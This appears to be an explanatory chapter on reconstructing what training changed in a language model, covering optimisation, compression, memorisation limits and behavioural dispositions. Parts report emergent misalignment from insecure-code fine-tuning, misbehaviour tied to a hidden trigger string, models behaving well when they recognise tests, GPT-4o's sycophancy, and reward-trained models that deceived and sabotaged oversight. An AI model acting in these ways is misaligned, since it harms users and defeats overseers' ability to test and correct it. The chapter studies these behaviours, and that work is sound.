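# Reconstructing what training changed in a model, and why

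## How training changes a model, and three questions about the change

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. How it responds to an input depends on its weights, a list of between a billion and a trillion numbers in modern models (Amo Alonso and Pavone, *Controllable AI*, 2026). Training sets these numbers by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them in response to examples and rewards. At the end, only the adjusted numbers remain, with no record of which example produced which habit. Anyone who wants to explain a habit afterwards has to reconstruct its history from other evidence. Staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent several months doing this when goblins kept appearing in their models' metaphors (OpenAI, *Where the goblins came from*, 2026).

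### Weights, loss and the update step

Training needs a measure of how badly the model is doing. The loss is that measure: a single number, high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones and low when they are close. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed put. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one backward sweep through the network, and training then moves every weight a short way against its slope:

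new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. A full training set is too large to process at every step, so the training program estimates the gradient from a small sample of examples (a mini-batch), takes a step, and draws another sample.

A toy model with one weight shows the procedure in full. The model ignores its input and always outputs its weight, w. The training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the loss is the average squared error:

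loss = [(w − 2)² + (w − 4)² + (w − 6)² + (w − 12)²] / 4

The gradient of this loss is 2(w − 6), because 6 is the mean of the four numbers. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first gradient is −12 and the first update moves w to 1.2. The gradient there is −9.6, so the second update moves w to 2.16. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 6. After twenty steps w is about 5.93, and it continues to approach 6, where the gradient is zero. The loss at 6 is 14 rather than zero, because no single number can match all four examples.

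The first step, from 0 to 1.2, is an average of four pulls. A mini-batch with only the 12 would have moved the weight to 2.4, and one with only the 2 would have moved it to 0.4. An example's pull also depends on when it arrives. The number 4 pulls the weight up when w is 0 but down once w has reached 5.

The weight difference is the total change over a stretch of training, which is the sum of all the steps. In the toy model it is 6. In real training the individual steps are harder to separate, because most developers use a refinement of the basic update. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the standard one, Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients and rescales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. The step after a given mini-batch therefore depends partly on earlier mini-batches.

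### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The developer feeds in a huge body of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training corpus for Claude Opus 5, a large model from the AI company Anthropic, contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications.

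Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining but on different examples, which pair prompts with good responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) formulates it as raising the probability of the response's tokens given the prompt. Amo Alonso and Pavone hold that this stage mostly draws out and formats abilities the model gained in pretraining. If they are right, a few thousand examples can change behaviour a great deal, because training only has to select among things the model could already do.

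In preference training, human annotators compare responses written by the model, which is less work than writing ideal responses themselves. In the standard version, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers first train a separate reward model on these comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then adjust the language model until its responses score well. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a shorter method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

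Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards higher scores. The model writes responses, a scoring rule rates them, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, which can write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The results of this stage are harder to explain later because the model produces the text that drives the updates during the run, and no dataset contains that text unless the developer logged it.

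The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the sequence of training stages for a recent open model. The model's developers ran pretraining, then "mid-training" (more text prediction on a chosen mixture of data), then an extension to longer documents, and after that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. An investigator can study one of these stages or several together. The starting model is the model before the stages under study, and the trained model is the model after them, so the trained model of one investigation may be the starting model of another.

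### Activations, checkpoints and adapters

A finished model's weights stay fixed when it runs, but its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next, vary with the input. In a language model, every layer produces one list of these numbers per token. An investigator can run the starting model and the trained model on the same sentence and subtract one set of activations from the other. This activation difference shows where the two models process that sentence differently, which the weight difference does not show directly.

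A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can compare a model at many points in training instead of only before and after. *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of experimental language models, includes 386 checkpoints, mostly saved 40 billion tokens apart. Each one stores the full state of training, so others can resume a run from that point as well as test the model there.

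Fine-tuning does not have to update all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a network's weights are in large matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. The method replaces a matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where the adapter BA is the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension. A square matrix of that size has about 16.8 million weights, while its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. *LoRA* reports that the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

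Adapters are convenient for studying learned changes because the product BA is the entire weight difference for its matrix, and deleting the adapter restores the starting model exactly.

### Three questions

Given a starting model and a trained model, an investigator can ask what changed, which data or updates caused the change, and whether anyone can undo it. The investigator can answer any one of these questions without answering the others, though the answers are easy to confuse.

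One question is what training changed. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows how the weights changed, but a list of a billion differences doesn't show how the model will behave. A useful answer names a behaviour and the conditions under which it appears, and even complete knowledge of the training data does not supply one. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response consisted only of code with a security flaw. They knew every example and correctly expected the model to write insecure code, which it did more than 80% of the time. But the model also gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, which they had not expected. It did so 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for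 the original GPT-4o. When the researchers trained on the same flawed code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for example for teaching purposes, the model did not show similar misbehaviour.

This effect, in which training on narrowly flawed examples leads to broad harmful behaviour, is called emergent misalignment, and it remains hard to predict. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats why the behaviour spreads so broadly as an open question, and notes that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce the effect. Such an adapter would have 8,192 trained numbers on a matrix of the size above.

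Which data or updates caused the change? To answer this, researchers ask whether the behaviour would have appeared if certain examples had been missing or a reward had been different. The direct test is to retrain the model without those examples or with the different reward. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers also use influence functions, which are formulas that estimate the outcome without retraining.

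A developer can measure a change well and still not know why it happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports on about 3,200 simulated sessions per model in which another AI system probed the model's behaviour. Opus 5 wrote that it might be in a test less often than three other recent Claude models did, "though it is unclear why". Anthropic had the training data and had run an automated review of roughly one and a half million episodes from the final phase of training. That review looked for cheating and unexpected actions, so it was not a failed attempt to explain this particular change. Still, the case suggests that having training records does little by itself to explain a change.

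Can anyone undo the change? Anyone who has kept an earlier checkpoint can crudely undo it by restoring that checkpoint, even without knowing the cause. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. An update to GPT-4o, fully released on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later. On 2 May it still had only an "early assessment" of the cause, which was that several changes, each beneficial when tested alone, may together have produced the behaviour. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Restoring the old version also discarded the rest of the update, including any improvements from its work on memory and fresher data. Removing one behaviour while keeping everything else the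 model learned is much harder.

Knowing what caused a bad behaviour does not guarantee that it can be removed. In experiments on emergent misalignment, the researchers choose the flawed examples themselves, so they know which dataset is responsible. Yet *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in a survey of attempted remedies, cites three after which the behaviour still appeared, at a reduced rate, in response to particular kinds of prompt, some of them entirely benign. Even stopping the fine-tuning early, which should prevent the problem altogether, removed it in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. If the behaviour no longer shows up in a test, that result alone does not establish whether the problem was removed or only suppressed.

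### Investigating from outside

In all of these cases the investigator works from outside the model, using the artefacts of training: weights and checkpoints, datasets, logs of the run, and outputs that anyone with access can collect by prompting the model. Access varies widely. Outsiders who study a commercial model through its public service may have only outputs. Many developers of open models publish only the final weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) released every stage, checkpoint and data point, and *SwaFlow* published the order in which its data arrived, which lets others regenerate the examples behind any step.

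A training update changes a model's weights, but the model keeps no record of the update. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), an educational jigsaw puzzle about AI, explains to the general public that a language model does not store its training texts as such and has no internal means of looking up where an answer came from. Models do, however, memorise some passages and can reproduce them word for word, as *FictionalQA* (2025) points out, but reciting a passage is different from knowing its source. Getting a model to name the document behind a fact took extra training in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), which attached an identifier to every document, continued pretraining on the labelled text, and then fine-tuned the model to give citations. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) follows a similar method with document titles. A model trained this way has learned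 to associate facts with labels, but it still has no access to the updates that produced those associations.

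## Learning as lossy compression

The training corpus of a large language model takes up far more space than the model's weights, so the weights cannot hold everything in it. Information theory, the mathematics of how many bits a message needs, gives ways to measure how much they hold. It also shows why someone with only the weights cannot, in general, recover the training examples.

### Describing data with a model

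Suppose someone wants to send the results of 1,000 coin flips, 900 of which came up heads. Writing 1 for each head and 0 for each tail takes 1,000 bits. A shorter message states the coin's bias and then lists the flips in a code suited to that bias. The best possible code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p, so a head takes about 0.15 bits and a tail about 3.32. The 900 heads take 137 bits and the 100 tails take 332, for a total of 469 bits. Stating the bias adds about 5 bits, by the standard estimate of ½ log₂ n for n observations. More digits would be wasted, because 1,000 flips do not determine the bias any more precisely.

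This is a two-part code:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimizes the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces the principle to the work of Jorma Rissanen and Peter Grünwald. A fair-coin model takes almost no bits to state but leaves 1,000 bits of data to encode. A model that lists every flip leaves no data to encode but is itself 1,000 bits long. The 474-bit message is shorter than both because its model describes the one regularity in the flips and leaves the rest as noise. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives a version for limited computing power that allows only programs that finish within a set time.

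With both parts, the receiver can rebuild the record exactly. If the sender drops the second part, the compression becomes lossy. The remaining 5 bits are enough to produce new sequences with about 90% heads, but not to recover the original. Roughly 2⁴⁶⁴ different sequences of 1,000 flips contain exactly 900 heads, and the bias is the same for all of them.

A trained language model resembles the first part of such a message. Its loss on the training text, converted from natural to base-2 logarithms, gives the length in bits of the second part, which is missing because the developer keeps only the weights. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary training lowers the loss without penalizing the length of the weights, so the weights can store pieces of the training text as well as its regularities.

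### Keeping what helps prediction

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, describes how much information a lossy code has to keep. The rate is the number of bits the code keeps about the source, and the distortion is the error the user will tolerate. An MP3 file, for instance, omits frequencies that most people cannot hear.

The information bottleneck applies this idea to prediction. Let X be an input, Y the thing to predict from it, and Z an internal representation of X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. A good representation should have a low I(X;Z) and a high I(Y;Z), so it minimises

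I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth.

For example, let X be the roll of a die and Y whether it is even. A representation that stores the whole roll has I(X;Z) = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 and I(Y;Z) = 1, so it scores 2.58 − β. One that stores only "odd" or "even" scores 1 − β, and one that stores nothing scores 0. Storing the parity is always better than storing the whole roll, and better than storing nothing when β exceeds 1.

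Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that neural networks learn in two phases, first gaining information about the target and then shedding irrelevant information about the input. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, looked for this pattern in large language models. To do this, they estimated the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of the models' activations, which are vectors of thousands of numbers. Their method scales each vector to length one, so that only its direction counts, and compares it with 100 random reference directions. It then divides each activation among the reference directions in proportions that depend on how closely the activation aligns with each one. Averaging these proportions over 10,000 samples of web text gives a probability distribution for each layer, and the entropy of that distribution measures how widely the activations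 spread.

The researchers then repeated the calculation using only the activations at one particular input token. If these are less spread out than activations in general, the activations carry information about the token. The average reduction in spread over all tokens estimates I(X;Z), and the same procedure with the tokens that follow estimates I(Y;Z). Longer contexts rarely occur more than once, so the researchers used runs of at most four tokens.

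Conklin and colleagues define a model's optimality as I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z). In the die example, storing only the parity gives 1, and storing the whole roll gives about 0.39. They tracked this ratio across the published checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Information about the output rose first. Then, as the loss began to level off, information about the input fell and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-weight version did the same, but the 1-billion version went through only the first phase and then drifted slowly away from the bound. Pythia 6.9B, an older model trained on much less text, was still expanding late in its training. So whether a model reaches the second phase seems to depend on both its size and how much data it was trained on.

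Across 47 open models, optimality had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The paper's more prominent figure, 0.76, is for how much the activations reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response, not optimality. Optimality had almost no correlation (0.07) with a test of following precise instructions. These comparisons are between finished models that differ in data, size and training recipe, so they do not establish that compression causes good performance.

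The team could not compute the true information-bottleneck limit for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens, so they measured optimality against the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) instead. They acknowledge that the true limit may require more input information than this line does. A model some distance from the line may therefore be closer to the best achievable compression than its ratio suggests.

Conklin and colleagues cite earlier objections to the two-phase theory. Andrew Saxe and colleagues argued in 2019 that the compression phase can result from the choice of non-linearity, the function each unit applies to its input. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued the same year that a network can generalise without compressing. The new results show that the pattern also occurs in larger networks, but they don't settle either objection. OLMo2 1B offers some support for the second, since it learned to predict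 text without the later compression.

I(X;Z) is also limited as a tool for reconstructing a model's history, because it measures how much information the activations carry about the current input, not how much the weights carry about the training data. In the toy model with one weight, the activations don't depend on the input, so they carry no information about it, but the weight still settled at 6 because of the numbers in the training set. Likewise, if a language model's activations carried little information about its input, that would not show that its weights had lost information about a particular training document.

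### How much fits in the weights

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) also measures storage in the weights in bits. It defines a string as memorised to the extent that the string's shortest code is shorter with the model than without it. But a model that has learned arithmetic can shorten the code for "2¹⁰⁰ = 1267650600228229401496703205376" without having seen that line. The paper therefore subtracts the bits that a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the data, can already save, and calls the remainder unintended memorisation.

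In their main experiment, the researchers trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so there was no general knowledge to subtract. Each token takes 11 bits to encode, so a string takes 704. Because one string doesn't help predict another, any reduction in the bits needed to encode a string after training must come from storage. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, total storage rose and then levelled off at a ceiling that grew with model size. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

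The ceilings averaged about 3.5 bits per weight, and a line fitted across the models gave the headline figure of 3.6. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.8, so most of the added precision was not used for storage. Since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data, these values are lower bounds on what the networks could hold.

Other experiments give different constants. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 figure with an estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li derived from synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar capacity test with random labels on another family of small transformers and found 0.78 bits per parameter. Storage also grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights in that test, but the rate evidently depends on the task and the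 model.

Morris and colleagues mention a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

and dividing by 15 trillion gives about 0.002 bits per token. An equal share for a 100-token passage would be 0.2 bits, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. With the constant of 0.78, the share would be smaller still, at about 0.0004 bits per token.

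This extrapolation rests on several assumptions. The models in the capacity experiment had at most 20 million parameters, so the rate would have to hold for a model 400 times as large. It would also have to carry over from random strings, which the small models trained on repeatedly, to real text that a large model may train on only once. Finally, the calculation assumes that all the capacity goes to individual passages, leaving none for grammar, facts or skills. The researchers used their capacity figure to predict how well an outsider could tell training texts from other texts by the model's loss, then tested the predictions on larger models, of about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The predictions came within three points where the task was very easy or very hard, but missed by up to nine in between. These results reasonably support the order of magnitude, but not the exact constant.

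Researchers also disagree about when memorisation happens. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports that generalisation comes first. The study trained small models on an artificial language with 60 words and a simple grammar. A model that gives every word equal probability needs 35.4 bits to encode a six-word sentence, and one that matches the grammar perfectly needs 20.9, so anything below 20.9 must reflect memory of particular sentences. Early in training, the bits needed for familiar and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9. Later, in the larger models only, familiar sentences dropped below 20.9 while unseen ones began to need more bits. The artificial grammar is much more regular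 than web text, which may explain part of the disagreement. In either case, two checkpoints from one run can differ in how much they rely on specific examples, even if both predict the training data well.

### Why some strings survive word for word

A model with an average capacity of 0.002 bits per training token can still recite whole paragraphs, because training does not divide the capacity equally among tokens. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token passage takes 3,000 bits, about one ten-millionth of the model's 28.8 billion bits.

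Repetition is one reason a passage gets more than its share of a model's capacity. In a two-part code, putting a 3,000-bit passage into the model saves nothing if the passage occurs once, because the bits only move from one part of the message to the other. If it occurs 1,000 times, the sender transmits it once instead of 1,000 times and saves almost 3 million bits. Gradient descent also tends to favor repeated passages, though it doesn't calculate this saving. Each copy pulls the weights in much the same direction, while the pulls of unrelated passages partly cancel.

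A model can memorise an unusual string even if it appears only once in the training data. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a collection of mostly English text and trained a 20-million-parameter model on more of it than the model could store. The model typically memorised the documents with the rarest words most. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised documents contained text in other languages, and the model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from its first token. This is probably because patterns learned from English do little to predict Japanese. The loss on a Japanese string would therefore stay high, keeping its gradient large, and few other examples would push the same weights in a different direction.

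Because of such passages, Lemley and Cooper (2026) warn in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the compression metaphor can mislead as well as help. Researchers have extracted verbatim or near-verbatim text of some copyrighted books from some models. But a compressed file always unpacks to the same contents, while a model holds statistical relationships that may or may not produce the passage on a given attempt. Lemley and Cooper conclude that no general statement about memorisation fits every work and every model.

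### Why training cannot in general be run backwards

Some training text survives in the weights, but even with enough effort the rest may not be recoverable. Examples affect the weights only through the updates they cause, so any feature of the data that doesn't change an update leaves no trace in the weights.

The next premise is that different data can cause the same updates. In the toy model, the gradient depends on the training numbers only through their mean. The sets 2, 4, 6, 12 and 5, 5, 7, 7 both have a mean of 6, so they move the weight in exactly the same steps. Even a complete set of checkpoints would not distinguish them. (A log of the loss would, because the final loss is 14 for one set and 1 for the other.)

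Finally, a method that receives only the weights must give the same answer whenever the weights are the same. If it returns 2, 4, 6 and 12, it is wrong whenever the data were 5, 5, 7 and 7. So no method can always recover the training data from the weights, however much computing power it has.

Large models have this problem too. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 128 billion possible settings. If ordinary text carries 3 bits per token, there are something like 2 to the power of 45 trillion plausible corpora of 15 trillion tokens. Many corpora must therefore lead to the same weights, though we can't tell from these numbers which ones or how similar they are.

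The path of training is also hard to retrace, even for someone who has the data. In the toy model, each step turns w into 0.8w + 1.2, so an investigator who knows the mean can undo a step by subtracting 1.2 and dividing by 0.8. But each division increases any rounding error by a quarter. The weight after twenty steps is 5.9308, and an investigator who recorded it as 5.93 and worked back would get a starting value of about −0.07 instead of 0. Over a hundred steps, any error grows by a factor of about 5 billion.

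Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) ran into this loss of information when they tried to reverse real training runs in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*. They point out that optimisation ideally takes every starting point to the same optimum, which makes it "a many-to-one mapping with no hope of inversion". Their optimiser also kept a running velocity for each weight and shrank it at every step, which destroyed its last digits. They could reverse training exactly only by saving those digits during the run and supplying the data again on the way back. When the velocity shrinks by a tenth at each step, saving the digits takes about 0.15 bits per weight per step. Reversal is therefore feasible for a developer who planned for it and saved the digits, which are themselves a record of the run.

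*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extended the many-to-one argument to detailed training logs. The log contains every checkpoint and the mini-batch that led to the next one, and an auditor can verify it by repeating the steps. Someone can forge the log by replacing a mini-batch with different examples that produce nearly the same update. In the toy model, the mini-batch 2 and 12 has the same mean as 7 and 7, so either one moves the weight from 0 to 1.4.

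Thudi and colleagues' proof for real networks relies on averaging. If σ² is the total variance of the updates from single examples and b is the size of the mini-batch, then a random mini-batch gives an update within ε of the average with probability at least 1 − σ²/(bε²), which approaches 1 as b grows. Two large mini-batches from the same source will therefore almost always produce updates within 2ε of each other, even if they share no examples. They also tried forging on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For a step that had used a particular image, they drew many random mini-batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With mini-batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the true ones by about one part in a million on their distance measure.

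Whether that is close enough depends on how precisely an auditor can check. Repeating a training step does not give identical results, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise for four small networks and compared it with the errors of forged steps. When the forger replaced every example in a mini-batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise in two common number formats, and at least 100 times in a coarser one. When the forger replaced only one example, the error sometimes fell to the level of the noise, but not reliably throughout training. There may be infinitely many exact forgeries if pixels can take any value, but Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding one made of valid images is computationally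 infeasible.

The two results are compatible. Weights and checkpoints do not logically determine the training data, but a log that names the examples is still good evidence if someone can rerun the steps on similar hardware. An auditor has to allow for hardware differences, because the noise between two different graphics processors was up to 100 times the noise on a single one.

### What the weights still reveal

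The many-to-one argument rules out a method that always recovers the whole dataset. It does not make every dataset equally likely. A final weight of 6 excludes 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose mean is 2.5. And an investigator who already knows that there were four numbers, three of them 2, 4 and 6, can work out that the last was 12. In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(data | weights) ∝ P(weights | data) × P(data)

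so the answer depends both on which datasets could have produced the weights and on how plausible each one was beforehand.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) recovered some of the training examples of small classifiers from their weights. After long training, the weights of certain networks approach a weighted sum of gradients from the examples nearest the boundary between classes. The attack searches for inputs that would satisfy this relation. Each weight supplies one equation, and small classifiers often have more weights than there are numbers in their training data, whereas language models have fewer weights than there are numbers in their pretraining data.

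Even having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a unique answer. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other training sets can satisfy the same relation. One can split an example into two, one on either side of the original, much as 6 and 6 in the toy data could become 5 and 7 without changing the mean. If the real examples leave some directions of the input space unused, the false examples can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones. In experiments on synthetic data and small photographs, the reconstructions got worse as the attacker knew less about the range of valid inputs.

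A convincing reconstruction is therefore weak evidence by itself. *Training Data Reconstruction* (2024) found that its searches often collapsed into repeated copies of one example, and that even realistic-looking outputs might not have been in the training set. An investigator with a short list of candidate datasets has an easier problem, because they can retrain on each one and compare the resulting weights with the model's.

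## What is learned: behavioural dispositions and how far they reach

Many different training sets could have produced the same model weights, but the weights determine how likely the model is to give each response to every possible input, including inputs that nobody will ever type. The result of training is therefore easiest to describe as a set of dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

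A language model's disposition to give a response of kind R to an input of kind C is a matter of degree, measured by the probability p(R | C). Training has changed the disposition if this probability differs between the starting model and the trained model. The reach of the change is the range of inputs over which the probability differs. In Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code, the change extended beyond coding requests to questions about gender roles and boredom.

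### Records, capabilities and prompts

A stored record holds particular content that someone can read back, like a line in a log. The toy model's final weight of 6 is a tendency to output 6, not a record of 2, 4, 6 and 12. Even a passage that a model has memorised is a disposition, though a very narrow one, to continue with the rest when given the opening words.

A capability is what a model can do given a suitable prompt, while a disposition is what it tends to do under stated conditions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers to them. So GPT-4o could already give bad advice when asked. After the researchers fine-tuned it on the incorrect answers, it gave harmful responses that nobody had asked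 for.

The current prompt can also produce a behaviour without any training. A model told to answer in Spanish will do so until someone deletes the instruction, and its weights don't change. To separate the two influences, an investigator can give the starting model and the trained model the same prompt and sample many answers from each. A reliable difference between the two sets of answers must come from training.

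### Masked and vanishing dispositions

Behavioural tests assume that something is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if, and only if, it would give that response were the stimulus to occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis. Later philosophers found counterexamples, some of which have close parallels in language models.

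In one kind of case, something masks the disposition. A glass wrapped in packing material is fragile, but it won't break when struck, because the packing absorbs the blow. *Teleological Dispositions* retells Alexander Bird's 1998 example, in which someone swallows a poison but takes an antidote in time. The poison is disposed to kill, but the victim survives.

Steering can mask a model's disposition in the same way. It adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered misaligned versions of the open model Gemma 2 9B and cut their rate of misaligned answers from 17–28% to about 1%. The weights were unchanged, so the misaligned behaviour should return when the steering stops. Steering can also mimic a disposition. When the researchers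 steered a well-behaved model the opposite way, up to 62% of its answers were misaligned, though its weights had not changed.

Other dispositions vanish when tested. In 1994, C. B. Martin described an "electro-fink", a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live at that instant. In reverse, the device makes a live wire dead whenever something touches it, so touching the wire could never reveal that it was live. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) adds the example of a fragile glass whose owner, a sorcerer, will make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. Lewis proposed looking for a causal basis, an intrinsic property that, if the object kept it long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. The basis of a glass's fragility is its molecular structure, and the basis of a model's dispositions lies in its weights.

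Prompting an ordinary model doesn't change its weights, so a prompt cannot act as a fink in Martin's sense. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it keeps the basis of its bad behaviour. But a test that includes some training can act as a fink. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% after 35 small steps. An investigator who fine-tuned a model on a few correct answers, perhaps to teach it the format of a test, might remove the tendency the test was meant to find. Training during a test could also create a tendency the model didn't have before. The same researchers found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned, and slightly incoherent, after five to ten steps of training on harmless text written by people.

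Behaviour tied to a rare trigger is harder to classify. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with an unusual string in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave misaligned answers to prompts with the string and normal answers to the rest. One could say that it has a wide disposition to misbehave, which something masks when the string is absent, or that it has a narrow disposition to misbehave when the string is present. Philosophers disagree in the same way about the packed glass. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that it is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without the packing.

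Both descriptions predict the same outputs, and a tester who doesn't know the string will probably see nothing wrong. But they suggest different places to look. If a wide disposition is being held back, other inputs might also release it, and an investigator should search for what those inputs have in common.

### What reward leaves behind

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples display the behaviour they teach. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies only a score, and it is tempting to conclude that the model learns to want high scores. The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects that inference with the slogan that reward is not the optimization target. His argument starts from what the score does in an update. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning,

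change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of the response's log-probability

Different training histories can produce identical models. Suppose a model has a single weight w and chooses between two responses, A and B, giving A the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 0, the two are equally likely. If the model produces A, the gradient of that response's log-probability is 0.5, so a score of 1 and a learning rate of 1 raise the weight to 0.5 and the probability of A to 62%. If the model instead produces B, the gradient is −0.5, and a score of −1 also raises the weight to 0.5. In both cases, the resulting model contains neither the score nor the rule behind it.

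On this view, reward selects among computations by strengthening whichever ones produced a well-rated response. It does nothing for a response the model never produces. A dog that sits for a biscuit also tastes the biscuit and may come to expect one, whereas reward only adjusts the model's weights.

The best reply is that, even on this account of the update, selection across enough varied tasks could produce a model that does pursue reward. A habit of writing tidy code scores well on some tasks, but a computation that predicts what the scorer will rate highly, and then produces it, scores well on every task, including those where the scorer makes mistakes. On Turner's view, a reward-pursuing model is possible but does not follow merely from training with reward. The disagreement is about whether such a computation appears early enough, and raises scores enough, to displace simpler habits.

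Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one field at a time, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers well beyond that field. In their written reasoning, some of the models took on characters such as a "bad boy persona". A desire for high scores would not obviously lead a model to give misaligned answers to questions that no grader had scored, so here reward seems to have selected a character. Results from models trained to cheat on real coding tasks are more ambiguous. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived and sabotaged oversight more, which a model pursuing reward might also do.

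### Narrow training with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a disposition that reaches much further than its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from Betley and colleagues' original experiment. Models trained on the same user requests paired with secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. Neither did models trained on data in which users asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, so insecure code alone is not enough either. The effect seems to depend on the model supplying flawed code to someone who has not asked for it.

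According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user uses prompts to get around a model's restrictions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a misaligned model can still refuse directly harmful requests while answering open-ended questions badly.

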